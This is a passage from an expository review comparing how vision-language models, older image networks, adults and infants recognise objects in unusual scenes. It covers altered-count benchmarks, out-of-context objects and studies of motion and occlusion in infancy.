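Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok 4, but more recent models do much better. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SABRE*, report 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. That score combines the counting questions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", on which the five 2025 models averaged 25%. Those models averaged far below 60% on both types of question, so combining the two does not explain the improvement. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compares AI models, ranked ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro first on 21 October 2026, with 83.6%. The site takes its scores from public evaluations, so the settings may differ from the original ones.

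The test has also been public since 2025, so developers may have trained models on its pictures or similar ones. New pictures are a better check. Lan and colleagues built a system that generates them, discards every question that Gemini 3.5 Flash answers correctly, and passes the rest to human reviewers. On the resulting test, Claude 4.6 averaged 31.3%, Kimi K2.6 23.3%, Qwen 3.5 23.0%, Gemini 3.5 22.3%, GPT-5.4 18.0% and Grok 4.3 17.8%.

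These scores are low by design, so they don't measure how often the models fail on odd pictures in general. However, the questions were filtered using only Gemini. If models made their mistakes independently, the other five should have answered most of these questions correctly. They didn't, which suggests that models from different companies share expectations or have trouble detecting the same details.

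One part of the test replaces an expected object with an unexpected one, such as putting a toaster in place of a microscope in a laboratory. The six models got between 0% and 10% of these cases right. A case counts as right only if the model answers four yes-or-no questions correctly, two about the picture before the change and two about the picture after it. A model could answer three of the four questions correctly in every case and still score 0%.

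### Objects that do not fit the scene

Tests with extra legs and stripes change the object, but in *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary photographs and changed the question. They took 50 yes-or-no questions from an existing test and rewrote each to ask about a different object, chosen so that the correct answer stayed the same but the scene suggested the opposite. For a baseball field, they replaced a question about a baseball bat with one about a vehicle, which was also present but less expected. For a country scene with a cow, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, which was also absent but much more plausible.

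The scores are F1, the measure that Gairola and colleagues used for DINOv3. For the answer "yes", it combines precision $P$, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the objects actually present for which it answers "yes":

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Li and colleagues calculated F1 for "yes" and for "no" and averaged the two, which penalises a model that always gives the same answer. In their larger test, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" every time. This was correct for half the questions, so its accuracy was 50%, but its average F1 was 33.3 (0 for "yes" and 66.7 for "no").

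GPT-5 scored 100 on the original 50 questions and 60.8 on the replacements. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 98.0 to 58.3, and InternVL3-9B and Janus-Pro-7B both fell from 96.0 to 58.0. A model that guessed would score about 50. With so few questions, a score near 60 could easily be off by 14 points in either direction, but chance can't explain a fall from 100.

Li and colleagues argue that the pictures can't be harder to make out, because they haven't changed. But the question is now about a different object, which may itself be harder to see. The vehicle may be smaller than the bat, or half hidden. A cow also looks more like a sheep than like a truck, so a model that wrongly answers "yes" about the sheep might be responding to the cow's appearance rather than to the field.

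The full test has 2,000 questions on 1,000 COCO photographs. For objects that were present, the researchers chose from those covering less of the picture than the median object. They gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects, and kept the small ones that it didn't predict would appear with them. For absent objects, they used CLIP to find ones that suited a similar photograph. When GPT-5 took the test, its "yes" answers had a precision of 84% and a recall of 71%, which gives an F1 of 77. Averaging this with the F1 for "no" answers gives 78.6. Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest of the 18 vision-language models, at 79.6. These scores are much higher than those on the 50 handmade questions, so a model's apparent weakness depends heavily on how researchers choose the objects.

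Li and colleagues also compared recall for objects of similar size in ORIC and in the older test, which is called POPE. These are GPT-5's results:

| Size of the object | POPE | ORIC |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.2% | 67.9% |
| Medium | 88.5% | 71.7% |
| Large | 94.3% | 84.3% |

GPT-5 missed more of the unexpected objects than of the expected ones in every size band, so size can't be the whole explanation. The bands are broad, though, and don't account for whether an object is partly hidden.

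A better design would put different objects in the same place. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to replace an object, such as a laptop in an office, with another of similar real-world size. Some replacements suited the scene well and others did not. The researchers then asked six small models (KOSMOS-2, Molmo, xGen-MM, Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of LLaVA-OneVision) to name the object at that position.

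Average accuracy was about 80% for the original objects, about 50% for different objects that suited the scene, and about 40% for objects that suited it less. Most of the fall came from changing the object, even to one that suited the scene. A newly drawn laptop in place of the original laptop also scored about 80%, so redrawing alone does not explain the fall. The replacements may have been harder to name. The scoring program compared each answer with a single label and accepted only close matches, so it marked "bus" wrong when the label was "car". Only the difference of about 10 points between the two kinds of replacement is good evidence that a mismatch with the scene matters. None of the source photographs contained people or animals.

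Merlo and colleagues also covered parts of the picture with random noise. When they covered the surroundings, accuracy on the worst-fitting objects kept rising as the noise got heavier, while accuracy on most other objects was highest with moderate noise. The scene therefore did the most harm to recognition of objects that didn't belong in it. When they put moderate noise over the object instead, accuracy fell to about 50% for the original objects and close to zero for all the replacements that were unlike the originals. As Bayes' rule predicts, with little evidence left from the object itself, the models tended to name something that suited the scene, which was often correct for the originals and almost never for these replacements.

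Backgrounds can also mislead some models in ordinary scenes. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, showed two models 2,392 objects, each in its original photograph and alone on grey. LLaVA 1.5-13B picked the right name from eight options 62% of the time with the background and 71% without it. InternVL3.5-14B, a newer model, did better with the background, scoring 91% compared with 76% without it.

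The multiple-choice format favoured models that use the background, because the seven wrong options were typical objects from the other seven kinds of scene. For a photograph of a bathroom, they included a kitchen object and a forest object, so a model that recognised the bathroom could often choose correctly without examining the object. This may partly explain why InternVL scored higher with the background than without it, but LLaVA scored lower.

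### Matched pairs of normal and altered objects

The main weakness of the extra-leg test was that some of its counts were hard for anyone. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *CounterCount*. They generated 554 pairs of pictures of familiar subjects, including animals, vehicles and logos. In each pair, one picture had the usual number of some part and the other a different number, such as four ears on a rabbit. Most of the numbers were small, and reviewers checked that the parts were clearly visible.

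Twenty-five people saw each picture for a few seconds and chose from four possible counts. The majority was right on 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. One person answering alone would probably have scored lower than 97.5%, because a majority vote hides individual mistakes. But the 48-point gap is too large to be explained by the voting, and the vote shows that the altered counts were clearly visible.

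Fourteen of the models were from the Qwen and Gemma families, whose weights anyone can download, and the other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, with 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B did best on the altered pictures, with 64.6%, followed by Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. Stronger models have come out since.

On the altered pictures, 39.1% of answers gave the usual count and 11.4% gave another wrong number, so the usual count made up 77% of the errors. The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual count for about 65% of pictures with parts removed and 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

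Results on the normal pictures also suggest that models were recalling numbers rather than counting. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, as one would expect if large numbers are harder to count. Accuracy on normal pictures showed no such decline, which is consistent with recall because a model can recall that a spider has eight legs as easily as that a bird has two.

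Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to make the models rely more on the picture. They blurred everything except the parts to be counted, to make the subject harder to recognise. Separately, they warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. They also let four of the models reason at length before answering, an option they had switched off in the main test.

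| Change | Models | Accuracy on altered pictures | Usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the rest of the picture | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| A warning | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Reasoning first | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |

The blurring result suggests that recognising the subject helps trigger the usual count, though a sharp leg or feather may still be enough to identify the animal. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the trigger was mainly the picture, not the name. The warning brought the models' average accuracy to only 53.8%. People scored 97.5% without it and 97.8% with it.

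The main results may understate what the models can do in normal use, because reasoning was switched off. The gain from reasoning was small in the experiment that measured it, but that experiment covered only two versions each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 might have gained more. Vo and colleagues had found that, on part of their test, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell when models reasoned for even longer. One of the models they tested, o3, answered 36% of questions without reasoning.

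### Whether models miss the evidence or overrule it

A model may answer "four" for a five-legged dog because it didn't detect the fifth leg, or because it detected the leg but its expectation overrode that evidence. A high rate of usual answers fits both explanations. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that a model with poor counting ability would scatter its errors over many numbers, but that isn't quite right. By Bayes' rule, a model that can't detect the legs should rely on what it learned about dogs in training and answer "four". Separating the two explanations requires evidence from inside the models or a change that affects only one of them.

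Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the features from models' image networks, and it reached 95.3% accuracy on the leg-counting task. The features therefore contained information about the extra leg before the language model began its answer. This result must come from models other than Gemini and o3, because the companies behind those two don't release their internal features. A probe can also pick up traces of editing that happen to accompany the extra leg.

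Another approach examines attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input when answering. Alzahrani and colleagues had marked the locations of the parts in question. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly on altered pictures, those locations received 35% more attention than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 20%. The correlation may not be causal, since clearer pictures might both attract more attention and be easier to count.

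The researchers therefore artificially increased the models' attention to those locations, without adding any new information. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across the 14 open models. However, the researchers tried 12 settings and kept the best for each model, which would produce some gain by chance. The result suggests that the models had some of the evidence but didn't use it, though this accounts for few of the errors.

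*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether enlarging a detail helps models that may have missed it because it was too small. It used PriVE-Bench, which covers missing parts, counts, logos, everyday objects and brain scans. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. Six versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-3 scored between 28% and 40% on the altered pictures. As a deliberate stress test, the prompts stated the usual fact before asking the question, so scores would probably be higher in ordinary use.

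The researchers then gave each model a crop or an enlarged view of the relevant part of the image. The more helpful of the two raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. For the other six models, the change with the better view ranged from −5.7 to +0.5 points. On the counting questions, even the better view lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. Poor visibility may explain some of GPT-5's and Claude's errors, but it explains few of the other models'. Showing the original and altered pictures side by side helped seven of the eight models and raised GPT-5's accuracy by 7.8 points.

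### What worked examples change

The best evidence that models detect what is in a picture but give a different answer comes from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, a Princeton study by Wang, Wu and colleagues (October 2026). Before asking about a picture, the researchers showed the model up to 32 other pictures with the same kind of question and the correct answers. These examples don't change the model's weights. The tasks were counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, and judging the direction or relative position of objects. The set contained 650 "real" pictures, in which the usual answer was correct, and 510 altered or unusual ones, in which it was wrong.

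With 16 worked examples, the largest version of Qwen3-VL, which has 235 billion parameters, improved by 27.2 points on the altered pictures and by 2.9 points on the real ones. The 32-billion version improved by 15.1 points on the altered pictures and lost 1.6 on the real ones. Each possible effect of the examples predicts a different pattern:

| What the examples might do | Altered pictures | Real pictures |
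|---|---|---|
| Show the model how to format its answer | Better | Better |
| Teach it to avoid the usual answer | Perhaps better | Worse |
| Make it rely more on the picture | Better | Little change |

The results match the last row. Sixteen examples are also very unlikely to teach a model to recognise legs or colours for the first time, so a model that answers correctly after seeing them probably had the ability already and was giving the usual answer instead. This agrees with the earlier finding that models can usually name the false colour of a recoloured strawberry when asked about that particular strawberry.

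One weakness of the argument is that the models already scored near the maximum on real pictures, so they had little room to improve there whatever the examples did. As a partial check, the researchers gave the models the same tasks with abstract shapes, which have no usual answer. The models scored high even without examples, so they mostly understood the format. The larger versions also gained less from examples on the shapes than on the pictures of animals, signs and objects.

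A second experiment avoided the problem because it used no examples. Wang and colleagues estimated which word each small region of the picture corresponded to inside the model. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some regions corresponded to "peacock" and others to "leg". They then stopped the model from using the "peacock" regions while it answered. In Gemma-4-31B, accuracy on the counting task rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Qwen3-VL-32B gained 14.2 points on counting, 15.0 on colour and 6.2 on shape. Blocking the same number of random regions worked less well on every task.

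Removing information can't give a model an ability it lacks, so the rise in accuracy shows that these models could already count some of the legs and that recognising the peacock had interfered with the counting. Worked examples similarly moved the models' attention from the regions that identified the animal to those that showed the answer.

By contrast, Vo and colleagues had found that examples of altered animals, such as five-legged pumas, did not help. Some reasoning models generated text questioning whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models, and the Princeton examples mixed normal and altered pictures and balanced the possible answers, which may have made them more convincing. Neither study tested which of these differences matters. The benefit also varied between models of similar size. Sixteen examples raised overall accuracy on the five tasks by 9.7 points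 for Qwen3-VL-32B and by 30.3 for Qwen3.5-27B. The gains for Gemma-4-31B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B fell between these.

The Princeton study also found cases in which the ability to count was itself weak. Worked examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. On real pictures, they lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's counting accuracy by 7.0 points. The model had probably started counting legs instead of recalling the number, and it sometimes miscounted ordinary animals that it would otherwise have got right.

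To test counting without any expectation, the researchers used 450 pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, which have no usual number for a model to recall. The examples helped with some numbers but not others, and for 10 and 15 shapes the model did worse than with no examples.

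## Comparisons of people and machines on the same still pictures

In the human checks for *Stranger Things* and *CounterCount*, most viewers were right about almost every picture. People make many more mistakes when they see a picture for only a fraction of a second, and more still when the setting is unusual.

### What people recognise in a glimpse

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, showed 96 students line drawings of places such as kitchens and streets. Each student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", then saw a drawing for 150 milliseconds, too short for a second look. A pattern of random lines then replaced the drawing, and a dot marked where one object had been. The student said whether that object was the named one.

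In many drawings, the object broke one or more of five rules. It floated in the air, appeared in an unlikely place (a hydrant in a kitchen), was in the wrong position in a likely place (a hydrant on top of a mailbox), was far too large or small, or let the background show through. Students missed 24.9% of the normal objects and 45.0% of those that broke a rule. Adjusting for which objects appeared and for their size, camouflage and distance from the centre of gaze reduced the difference to 12.6 percentage points.

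Psychologists often measure such performance with a number called d′, which tries to separate seeing from guessing:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ and $F$ are the shares of "yes" answers when the object was there and when it wasn't, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of zero means the answers contain no information about whether the object was there. After the adjustments, d′ was 1.70 for normal objects, 1.42 for objects in an unlikely place, 1.24 for floating objects, 1.05 for objects in the wrong position and 0.61 for objects of the wrong size. Objects that let the background show through were no harder to detect than normal ones.

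An odd object did not make the normal objects around it harder for people to detect. But when Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room, the detector they were testing sometimes changed its labels for other objects.

In a second experiment, 48 people knew which object to check and where it would appear, and judged whether anything was wrong with it. They noticed 88% of the violations and wrongly reported a violation in 10% of normal cases. People can therefore often tell at a single glance that something is odd, but a classifier with a fixed list of object names has no output for that judgment.

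Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, describes Hollingworth and Henderson's 1998 objection to a method used by Biederman and colleagues. People say "yes" to "sofa" more readily after seeing a living room than after seeing a street, whether or not a sofa was there. Suppose a student sees no objects, and says "yes" 40% of the time when the object suits the scene and 20% of the time when it doesn't. True sensitivity (d′) is zero in both cases. But if a researcher averages the two false-alarm rates, as Biederman and colleagues did, the 30% average gives a d′ of 0.27 for suitable objects and −0.32 for unsuitable ones. Hollingworth and Henderson reproduced the effect with averaged rates, but it disappeared when they kept the rates separate.

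The objection applies mainly to objects in unlikely places. A hydrant belongs on a street whatever its size, so guessing from the name and the setting can't easily explain why students missed so many wrongly sized objects.

Davenport's thesis also reprints experiments, published with Mary Potter in 2004, in which nobody suggested a name to the viewers. Twelve people saw 28 colour photographs, each shown for 80 milliseconds and followed by a scrambled picture, and typed the name of the main object. The researchers had pasted the object into a suitable setting, such as an African plain for a zebra, or an unsuitable one, such as a living room. People named 82% of the objects correctly in suitable settings and 68% in unsuitable ones. A separate group named 91% correctly on a plain white background, perhaps because the outlines were clearer.

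In 168 views of objects in unsuitable settings, people named the object that would have suited the setting only once. More often they gave no answer, a vague one or the name of something that looked similar. The programs that labelled Shane's sheep often gave the label of an animal that suited the surroundings. However, people could leave the answer blank, which a softmax classifier can't do.

Davenport (2007) found that people named objects more accurately beside a related object than beside an unrelated one, whether or not the objects suited the background. The models in *Stranger Things* were similarly affected by unusual neighbouring objects.

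An expected setting can make some visual tasks harder. *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports two online experiments with 300 people, who were worse at detecting changes to objects, and at telling objects apart, when the objects suited the scene. One theory is that the brain processes expected things less thoroughly. The evidence that a suitable setting helps is therefore stronger for naming objects than for noticing their details.

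### Pasted objects seen by people and networks

In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed people 2,259 COCO photographs of 55 kinds of object. A box first marked the object's position, then the photograph appeared, usually for 200 milliseconds, and people typed one word to name the object. Shown only the contents of the box, they correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Seeing the whole photograph multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but by only 1.1 for the largest. Context helped most when the object itself provided little evidence, as Bayes' rule predicts.

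The researchers built a network, CATNet, that combines an enlarged view of the object with a view of the whole picture. Context multiplied its accuracy by 2.5 for the smallest objects and by 1.05 for the largest, so people gained more from context than the network did.

In another experiment they pasted objects into photographs with matching or wrong backgrounds. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, compared people's results with those of CATNet and three other networks. CRTNet is a newer design that also combines the object with its surroundings. Faster R-CNN is an object detector, here given the position of the object, and DenseNet received only the cropped object. These are the percentages correct for objects about 4 degrees across, or roughly twice the width of a thumb at arm's length:

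| | Original photograph | Object alone | Matching background | Wrong background | Matching minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 27.2 |
| CRTNet | 91.5 | 76.6 | 87.3 | 51.1 | 36.2 |
| CATNet | 72.8 | 38.9 | 71.2 | 24.5 | 46.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.1 | 42.9 | 53.2 | 39.0 | 14.2 |
| DenseNet | 67.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 55.4 | 6.9 |

The last column compares two pasted versions, so it partly controls for editing. Overall and at all four object sizes, people lost less than CRTNet and CATNet, the two networks designed to use context, and more than Faster R-CNN. DenseNet lost 6.9 points even though its input included almost none of the background, which suggests that a few points of the other losses may come from edges or slivers of background inside the crop.

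Pasting the smallest objects onto another matching background lowered people's accuracy from 56.0% to 18.8%, but CRTNet's only from 50.2% to 43.9%. Bomatter and colleagues suggest that the cause may be wrong relative sizes, unnatural edges or the loss of clues specific to the original photograph. If the sizes or lost clues caused the drop, people were using more than the general type of scene to recognise the objects.

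### Floating mugs and giant apples

Pasting an object into a new photograph can change its position, relative size and companions all at once. Bomatter and colleagues therefore generated 15,773 pictures of 36 kinds of household object with a simulator of furnished apartments, which let them control these changes separately:

| Condition | What changed | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | 2,309 |
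| No context | Grey or random noise replaced the room | 2,309 |
| Gravity | The object floated 25 cm higher | 2,934 |
| Companions | The object was on an unlikely surface, such as a microwave in a bathroom | 1,453 |
| Gravity and companions | The object floated in an unlikely place | 910 |
| Size | The object was two, three or four times its normal size | 5,858 |

Each experiment had 400 participants, who again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and typed one word. Lifting an object off its support, placing it among objects it rarely appears with and enlarging it each lowered accuracy. Small floating objects were slightly harder to name than the same objects shown without the surrounding room. Making objects float in an unlikely place lowered accuracy much more, and for small objects it fell well below the level without the room.

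The result for enlarged objects is the most surprising, because larger objects are normally easier to recognise. Enlarging the object must have harmed recognition enough to outweigh that advantage.

CRTNet showed a similar pattern but was less accurate than people overall, especially on small objects. Normal surroundings raised its accuracy by 4 points compared with no context. For small objects, it was less accurate in every unusual condition than with no context.

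CRTNet makes one prediction from the object alone, $y_t$, and another from the object and its surroundings, $y_{t,c}$. It then averages them:

$$y_p = p\,y_t + (1-p)\,y_{t,c}$$

The weight $p$ is the network's estimate of how reliable the object-only prediction is. In an invented example, a lamb in someone's arms gets an 80% share for "sheep" from the object alone, but 10% when the network also uses the surroundings. With $p$ at 0.9, the final share is 73%. If the lamb is blurred and $p$ falls to 0.2, the share is 24%. Such a network can therefore rely heavily on context only when the object is unclear.

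Bomatter and colleagues also correlated the average accuracies of people and networks across 12 conditions (six kinds of picture at two object sizes). CRTNet's correlation with people was 0.89, compared with 0.73 for Faster R-CNN, 0.66 for DenseNet and 0.36 for CATNet. But a version of CRTNet that used only the object also reached 0.89, so the correlation is weak evidence that CRTNet uses context as people do. It may largely reflect that both people and CRTNet are less accurate on small objects.

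### Large objects that people miss

People can also do worse than networks because of context. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) gave 60 people one second to search computer-drawn scenes for an object such as a toothbrush. In some scenes the object was three to four times too large for its surroundings. People missed these oversized objects more often than normal ones. Even when they looked straight at the object, they missed 24% of the oversized ones and 12% of the normal ones.

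When the researchers enlarged the whole scene along with the object, people found the object almost every time, so its size on the screen did not explain the misses. To check whether the enlarged objects were hard to recognise, the researchers asked 105 other people to name them on a plain grey background. For the 30 objects that more than 80% of these people recognised, the miss rates in the scenes were still 29% at the oversized scale and 16% at the normal scale.

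Three detectors (Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO) did not have this trouble, and the probabilities they gave to the objects did not fall when the objects were too large. But Faster R-CNN also labelled a computer keyboard near someone's hand "cell phone" with a probability of 0.5, although the keyboard was five times as large as the hand. People with one second to look rarely made this kind of mistake. Eckstein and colleagues had chosen pictures that fooled Faster R-CNN, so this comparison does not show how often the detector makes such mistakes. They conclude that ignoring objects of an implausible size is a useful strategy, because it rules out lookalikes quickly and real objects are rarely so far from their usual size.

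The result may also not apply to every kind of network. CRTNet, which combines an object with its surroundings, did worse on oversized objects in the simulated rooms. *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?* found that detectors searched simple displays almost perfectly, while a network that gives one label to the whole image had limits similar to people's.

People adapted to the oversized objects. The difference in detection persisted through five blocks of seven trials each but shrank in the last. *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (2022) likewise found that people quickly learn new associations between objects and surroundings and can use them to infer an object they can't see.

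### Conditions of a fair comparison

Zhang and colleagues counted answers as correct if they matched words that other people had typed with unlimited viewing time. An unhurried person was therefore unlikely to do badly, so the tests needed short exposures to produce enough errors to study. But short exposures put people at a disadvantage, because the eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze and 200 milliseconds leaves no time to look elsewhere. A network can process the whole picture in that test.

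Exposure time alone is a poor measure of how long people process a picture. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy was much the same whether people saw a picture for 50, 100 or 200 milliseconds, probably because the brain keeps working on an image after it disappears. Showing a patterned image immediately after an exposure of 50 or 100 milliseconds reduced the benefit of context, but did not affect how well people named objects shown alone. Using context therefore seems to need extra processing.

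The answer format also affects the scores, because CATNet chose from 55 labels while people could type any word. Suppose both can make out only a small, pale container. If "cup" and "bowl" are the only labels that fit, the network has an even chance of being right, while a person might type "dish" or nothing. But people got credit for any word that the unhurried viewers had used. Davenport scored answers more strictly, marking "animal" wrong for a zebra.

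Comparing each participant's losses between conditions avoids some of these problems, since the rules stay the same, but not all of them. A person who names only 18.8% of the smallest objects on matching backgrounds cannot lose more than 18.8 percentage points on mismatched ones. Bomatter and colleagues also call a completely fair comparison close to impossible, because people have decades of visual experience. Their networks had also learned from photographs before being tested on computer-drawn rooms.

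*Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* points out that two systems can be equally accurate without working alike. If a person and a network each get 80% of pictures right and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will differ on the remaining 32%. *Ultra-rapid object categorization in real-world scenes with top-down manipulations* gives an example, in which Faster R-CNN correctly categorised all five of the pictures that people had found hardest in a brief view. Comparing errors picture by picture would therefore be more informative than correlating averages.

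### Newer models and the remaining difference

More recent models use helpful context more as people do. Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh (2026), in *VLMs using language-guided inference capture context-sensitivity of human object recognition behavior*, compared recognition of objects in intact simulated rooms and in scrambled versions, which keep the balance of coarse and fine detail but make the room unrecognisable. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Human-Like Contextual Object Recognition Emerge from Language Supervision and Language-Guided Inference?*, reports that intact rooms helped people most when the object was partly hidden, crowded by others or seen from an unusual angle. Conventional image networks did not show this benefit, but models trained with language, such as CLIP, came close to human accuracy.

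Misleading context can still affect vision-language models. CLIP recognised fewer waterbirds on land than on water, and Merlo and colleagues found that surroundings helped newer models with objects that fit the scene but distracted them from those that didn't. Models that come to use context more as people do may also become more vulnerable to odd scenes.

Odd settings lower accuracy both for networks and for people who glimpse a picture briefly, and the effect differs mainly in degree. On pasted objects, people lose more accuracy than some networks and less than others. The difference is larger when people have more time: with a few seconds per picture, they far outscored the models in *CounterCount*, even when some of the models reasoned before answering.

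Some differences between people and machines may still be differences in kind rather than degree. People automatically see a partly covered object as a whole object with something in front of it. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* tested for this effect in VGG-16, an older image network, and did not find it. This could matter for a picture of a lamb held in someone's arms, which hide part of its body, but the result does not show whether current models have the same limitation.

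In *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, people detected cars and pedestrians in photographs with 93% accuracy, while two older networks scored between 77% and 88%. The paper suggests that people and networks differ partly because the networks learned from still pictures in which each object came with its surroundings. People often watch an object leave a scene or move across a still background, so they can learn about the object and its surroundings separately.

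## Motion and viewpoint: studies of infants, newly sighted people and models trained on video

According to one hypothesis, classifiers mislabel sheep in odd scenes because their training doesn't show them the same animal moving or from different sides. Each photograph in the training set usually shows a different sheep from a single position, whereas someone who lives near sheep has watched them turn round, lie down and disappear behind walls.

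The hypothesis could explain the difference between people and classifiers only if it is about learning. On this reading, motion and changing viewpoints teach people which parts of a scene belong to the object and which to the background, and people can then use what they have learned to recognise a sheep in a photograph. Recognition itself does not require motion, at least in adults, who can tell from the still sheep photographs that the animal in someone's arms is a lamb.

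### Cues that a single photograph lacks

Parts that move together usually belong to one object. When a sheep crosses a field, its head, wool and legs move together while the grass stays still. This difference in motion distinguishes the sheep from the grass equally well whatever colour the sheep is.

The background also shifts by a different amount from the object when the viewer moves, an effect called motion parallax. If a viewer steps sideways by a distance $t$, something straight ahead at a distance $Z$ appears to shift by an angle of roughly

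$$\theta \approx \frac{t}{Z}$$

in radians. After a step of 10 cm, a lamb 2 metres away shifts by about 2.9 degrees and a hillside 50 metres away by about 0.1 degrees. The sudden change in the size of the shift marks the lamb's outline. It is a poor guide at the lamb's feet, because the grass there is almost as close as the lamb.

Finally, a sheep is still the same sheep after it turns round or walks into a barn. The two-number description of a photograph from the section on theory shows what a classifier could learn from this. The first number was 1 for a lamb, and the second was 3 for a field and −3 for someone's arms. Suppose a video shows a lamb in a field, (1, 3), and then a farmer picks it up, (1, −3). If training requires the classifier to give both frames the same score, its weights for the animal and the setting must satisfy

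$$w_a + 3w_s = w_a - 3w_s$$

This is true only if $w_s$ is zero, so the classifier has to ignore the setting, even though nobody has labelled either frame. (A classifier that gave every picture the same score would also meet the requirement, so real training methods include something to prevent that.) But if the lamb stays in the field throughout, every frame is (1, 3) and the requirement puts no limit on $w_s$. By this argument, video helps only when the background changes while the object stays in view.

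By the same reasoning, training on video would probably help less with unusual colours. A white sheep is white in nearly every frame, apart from changes in the light, so following it would do little to stop a classifier from using white as evidence of a sheep.

Labelled still images can have the same effect, as the added photograph of a dog in a field did in the earlier example. But someone has to label them, and the collection has to include the right photographs.

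### Infants and partly hidden objects

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested whether four-month-olds use motion to work out which visible parts belong to the same object. They repeatedly showed each infant a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block, until the infant's looking time had fallen by half. They then removed the block and showed either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap where the block had been. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new, so an infant who had perceived a single rod behind the block should look longer at the two pieces.

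The table shows how much longer infants looked at the first showing of each test object than at the last showing of the original display. Each row represents a group of 16 infants.

| Original display | One whole object | Two pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moving behind a still block | +0.6 s | +32.2 s |
| Still rod, still block | +3.5 s | +4.6 s |
| Still triangle, still block | +3.7 s | +3.3 s |
| Rod and block moving together | +9.9 s | +11.7 s |
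| Still rod, moving block | +0.2 s | +0.4 s |
| Rod and a different shape moving together behind a still block | +5.4 s | +19.6 s |

When the rod had moved from side to side behind the block, the infants looked longer at the two pieces than at the whole rod, as if the pieces surprised them. A comparison group, which had first seen only the top of the rod move, looked equally at both, so the pieces weren't simply more interesting. When nothing had moved, infants showed no preference, although the ends of the rod were the same colour and lined up. They could tell the test objects apart, since infants who had first seen a whole rod in front of the block looked longer at the broken one, and those who had first seen a broken rod there looked longer at the whole one. They had also noticed the still rod, since they looked longer at the test pieces when the gap between them was made larger than the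 block.

The last row is the closest to the problem of the orange sheep. The black rod was above the block, and an irregular red shape with black speckles was below it. The two parts differed in colour, texture and outline, yet infants who had seen them move together looked longer when they turned out to be separate. The evidence is a little weaker than for the plain rod, because the comparison with a group that had not seen the display was only marginally significant.

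The fourth row is the closest to the case of a lamb carried in someone's arms, because the arms hide part of the lamb as the block hid part of the rod. When the rod and the block moved together, infants did not seem to see the rod as a separate object. Kellman and Spelke suggest that the shared movement may have joined all the visible surfaces into one. A carried lamb moves with the person carrying it, so motion is a poor cue in the same scene where classifiers make mistakes. A child would have to recognise the lamb from having seen sheep walk about on their own.

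There is less evidence that infants use motion parallax, the shift in view caused by their own movement. In *Object and Observer Motion in the Perception of Objects by Infants*, Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) moved 16 infants of about 16 weeks back and forth in a chair in front of a still rod and block. The distances were set so that the rod shifted against the block and the background by the same angles as in the first experiment. The infants paid it about as much attention as a display in which nothing moved, and did not see the rod as one object. For another group, the rod moved with the chair and hardly shifted in the infants' view, but they still responded to it as moving. At this age, then, infants used an object's real movement and not the changes in view that their own movement produced. But the researchers moved the chair, and a child who crawls or walks might learn more from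 a change of view.

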